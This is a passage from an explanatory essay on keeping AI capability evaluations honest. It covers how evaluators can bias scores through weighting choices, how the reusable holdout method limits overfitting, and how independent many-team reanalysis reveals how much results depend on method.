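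In this benchmark, the AI agent does the analysis blind, while its evaluators know the answers. The evaluators also chose the experts' reference analysis and the weights for parts of the score, such as how well the agent's model fits the data. Novák and colleagues acknowledge that the scores depend on both choices. Hiding the answers from the agent doesn't stop evaluators from favoring weights that produce a ranking they like. To prevent that, they would have to set the weights before seeing any scores.

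### How many times can evaluators look?

A held-out set becomes less reliable with reuse, because each time evaluators change something in response to a score on it, they fit their setup a little more closely to those particular tasks.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) proposed a remedy in *The Reusable Holdout*. The analyst can use the held-out data only through a program that reveals as little as possible about it. When the analyst requests a score, the program compares the results on the development and held-out data. If they are close, it returns the development result, which the analyst already had. If they are far apart, it returns the held-out result with a small random number added. After doing this a fixed number of times, the program stops returning results.

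Suppose elicitors have 1,000 development tasks and 1,000 held-out tasks, and the program tolerates a gap of 4 percentage points. A new prompt scores 23 percent on the development tasks and 22 percent on the others, so the program returns 23. Another prompt scores 25 percent on the development tasks but only 17 percent on the held-out ones. The program returns a number near 17, and the elicitors learn that they have overfitted. The random number keeps them from working out exactly how the held-out tasks went, and the budget limits how often they can learn anything new. (The actual method also adds random noise to the tolerance.)

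Dwork and colleagues showed this on simulated data with random labels, which no method could predict better than chance. An analyst who repeatedly checked results on an ordinary held-out set built a predictor that seemed to do much better than chance on that set. With the reusable version, the analyst could see that the predictor did no better than chance.

This method would be hard to use for a capability threshold. With 50 tasks in each set and a success rate of 10 percent, chance would often produce a gap of 6 points between the sets, and sometimes 12. A small tolerance would use up the budget on false alarms, while a large one would miss real overfitting. The method suits large sets of cheap questions better than a few dozen expensive cyber tasks.

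It also doesn't keep the evaluators blind. When the program signals that the two scores are close, the elicitors know roughly how the held-out tasks went, so they could still stop too early.

### Asking another team

Repeating an analysis independently can expose errors that preregistration and blinding would not catch. The psychologists Raphael Silberzahn and Eric Uhlmann reported that Germans with noble-sounding surnames, such as König (king), were more likely to become managers. A skeptical colleague, Uri Simonsohn, asked for the data, used a better method, and found no such effect. The three then published a joint correction.

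Silberzahn and Uhlmann's *Many Hands Make Tight Work* (2015) describes a project in which 29 teams used the same data on football players to test whether referees give more red cards to players with dark skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant link and nine did not. The median estimate was that dark-skinned players were 1.3 times as likely to get a red card, but individual estimates ranged from a slight tendency in the opposite direction to a very large effect. Any one of these analyses could have been published alone as the answer.

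Repeating an analysis with different teams reveals this kind of spread. A single blind team would have frozen one of the 29 analyses and reported its result without bias, but readers would not have known how much that result depended on the choice of method. For an AI evaluation, a second team with its own prompts and tools could show how much the first team's elicitation had missed.

But repeating an analysis on the same data can't correct a flaw in the data, and repeating it openly lets the second team see the first team's answer. Silberzahn and Uhlmann partly dealt with this by borrowing from blinding. Before anyone saw the other teams' results, the organizers sent all the researchers anonymized descriptions of each team's method. The researchers rated the methods and gave detailed feedback, and each team could then revise its analysis. AI evaluators at different organizations could review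 one another's elicitation and scoring plans in the same way, before any of them knew the results.
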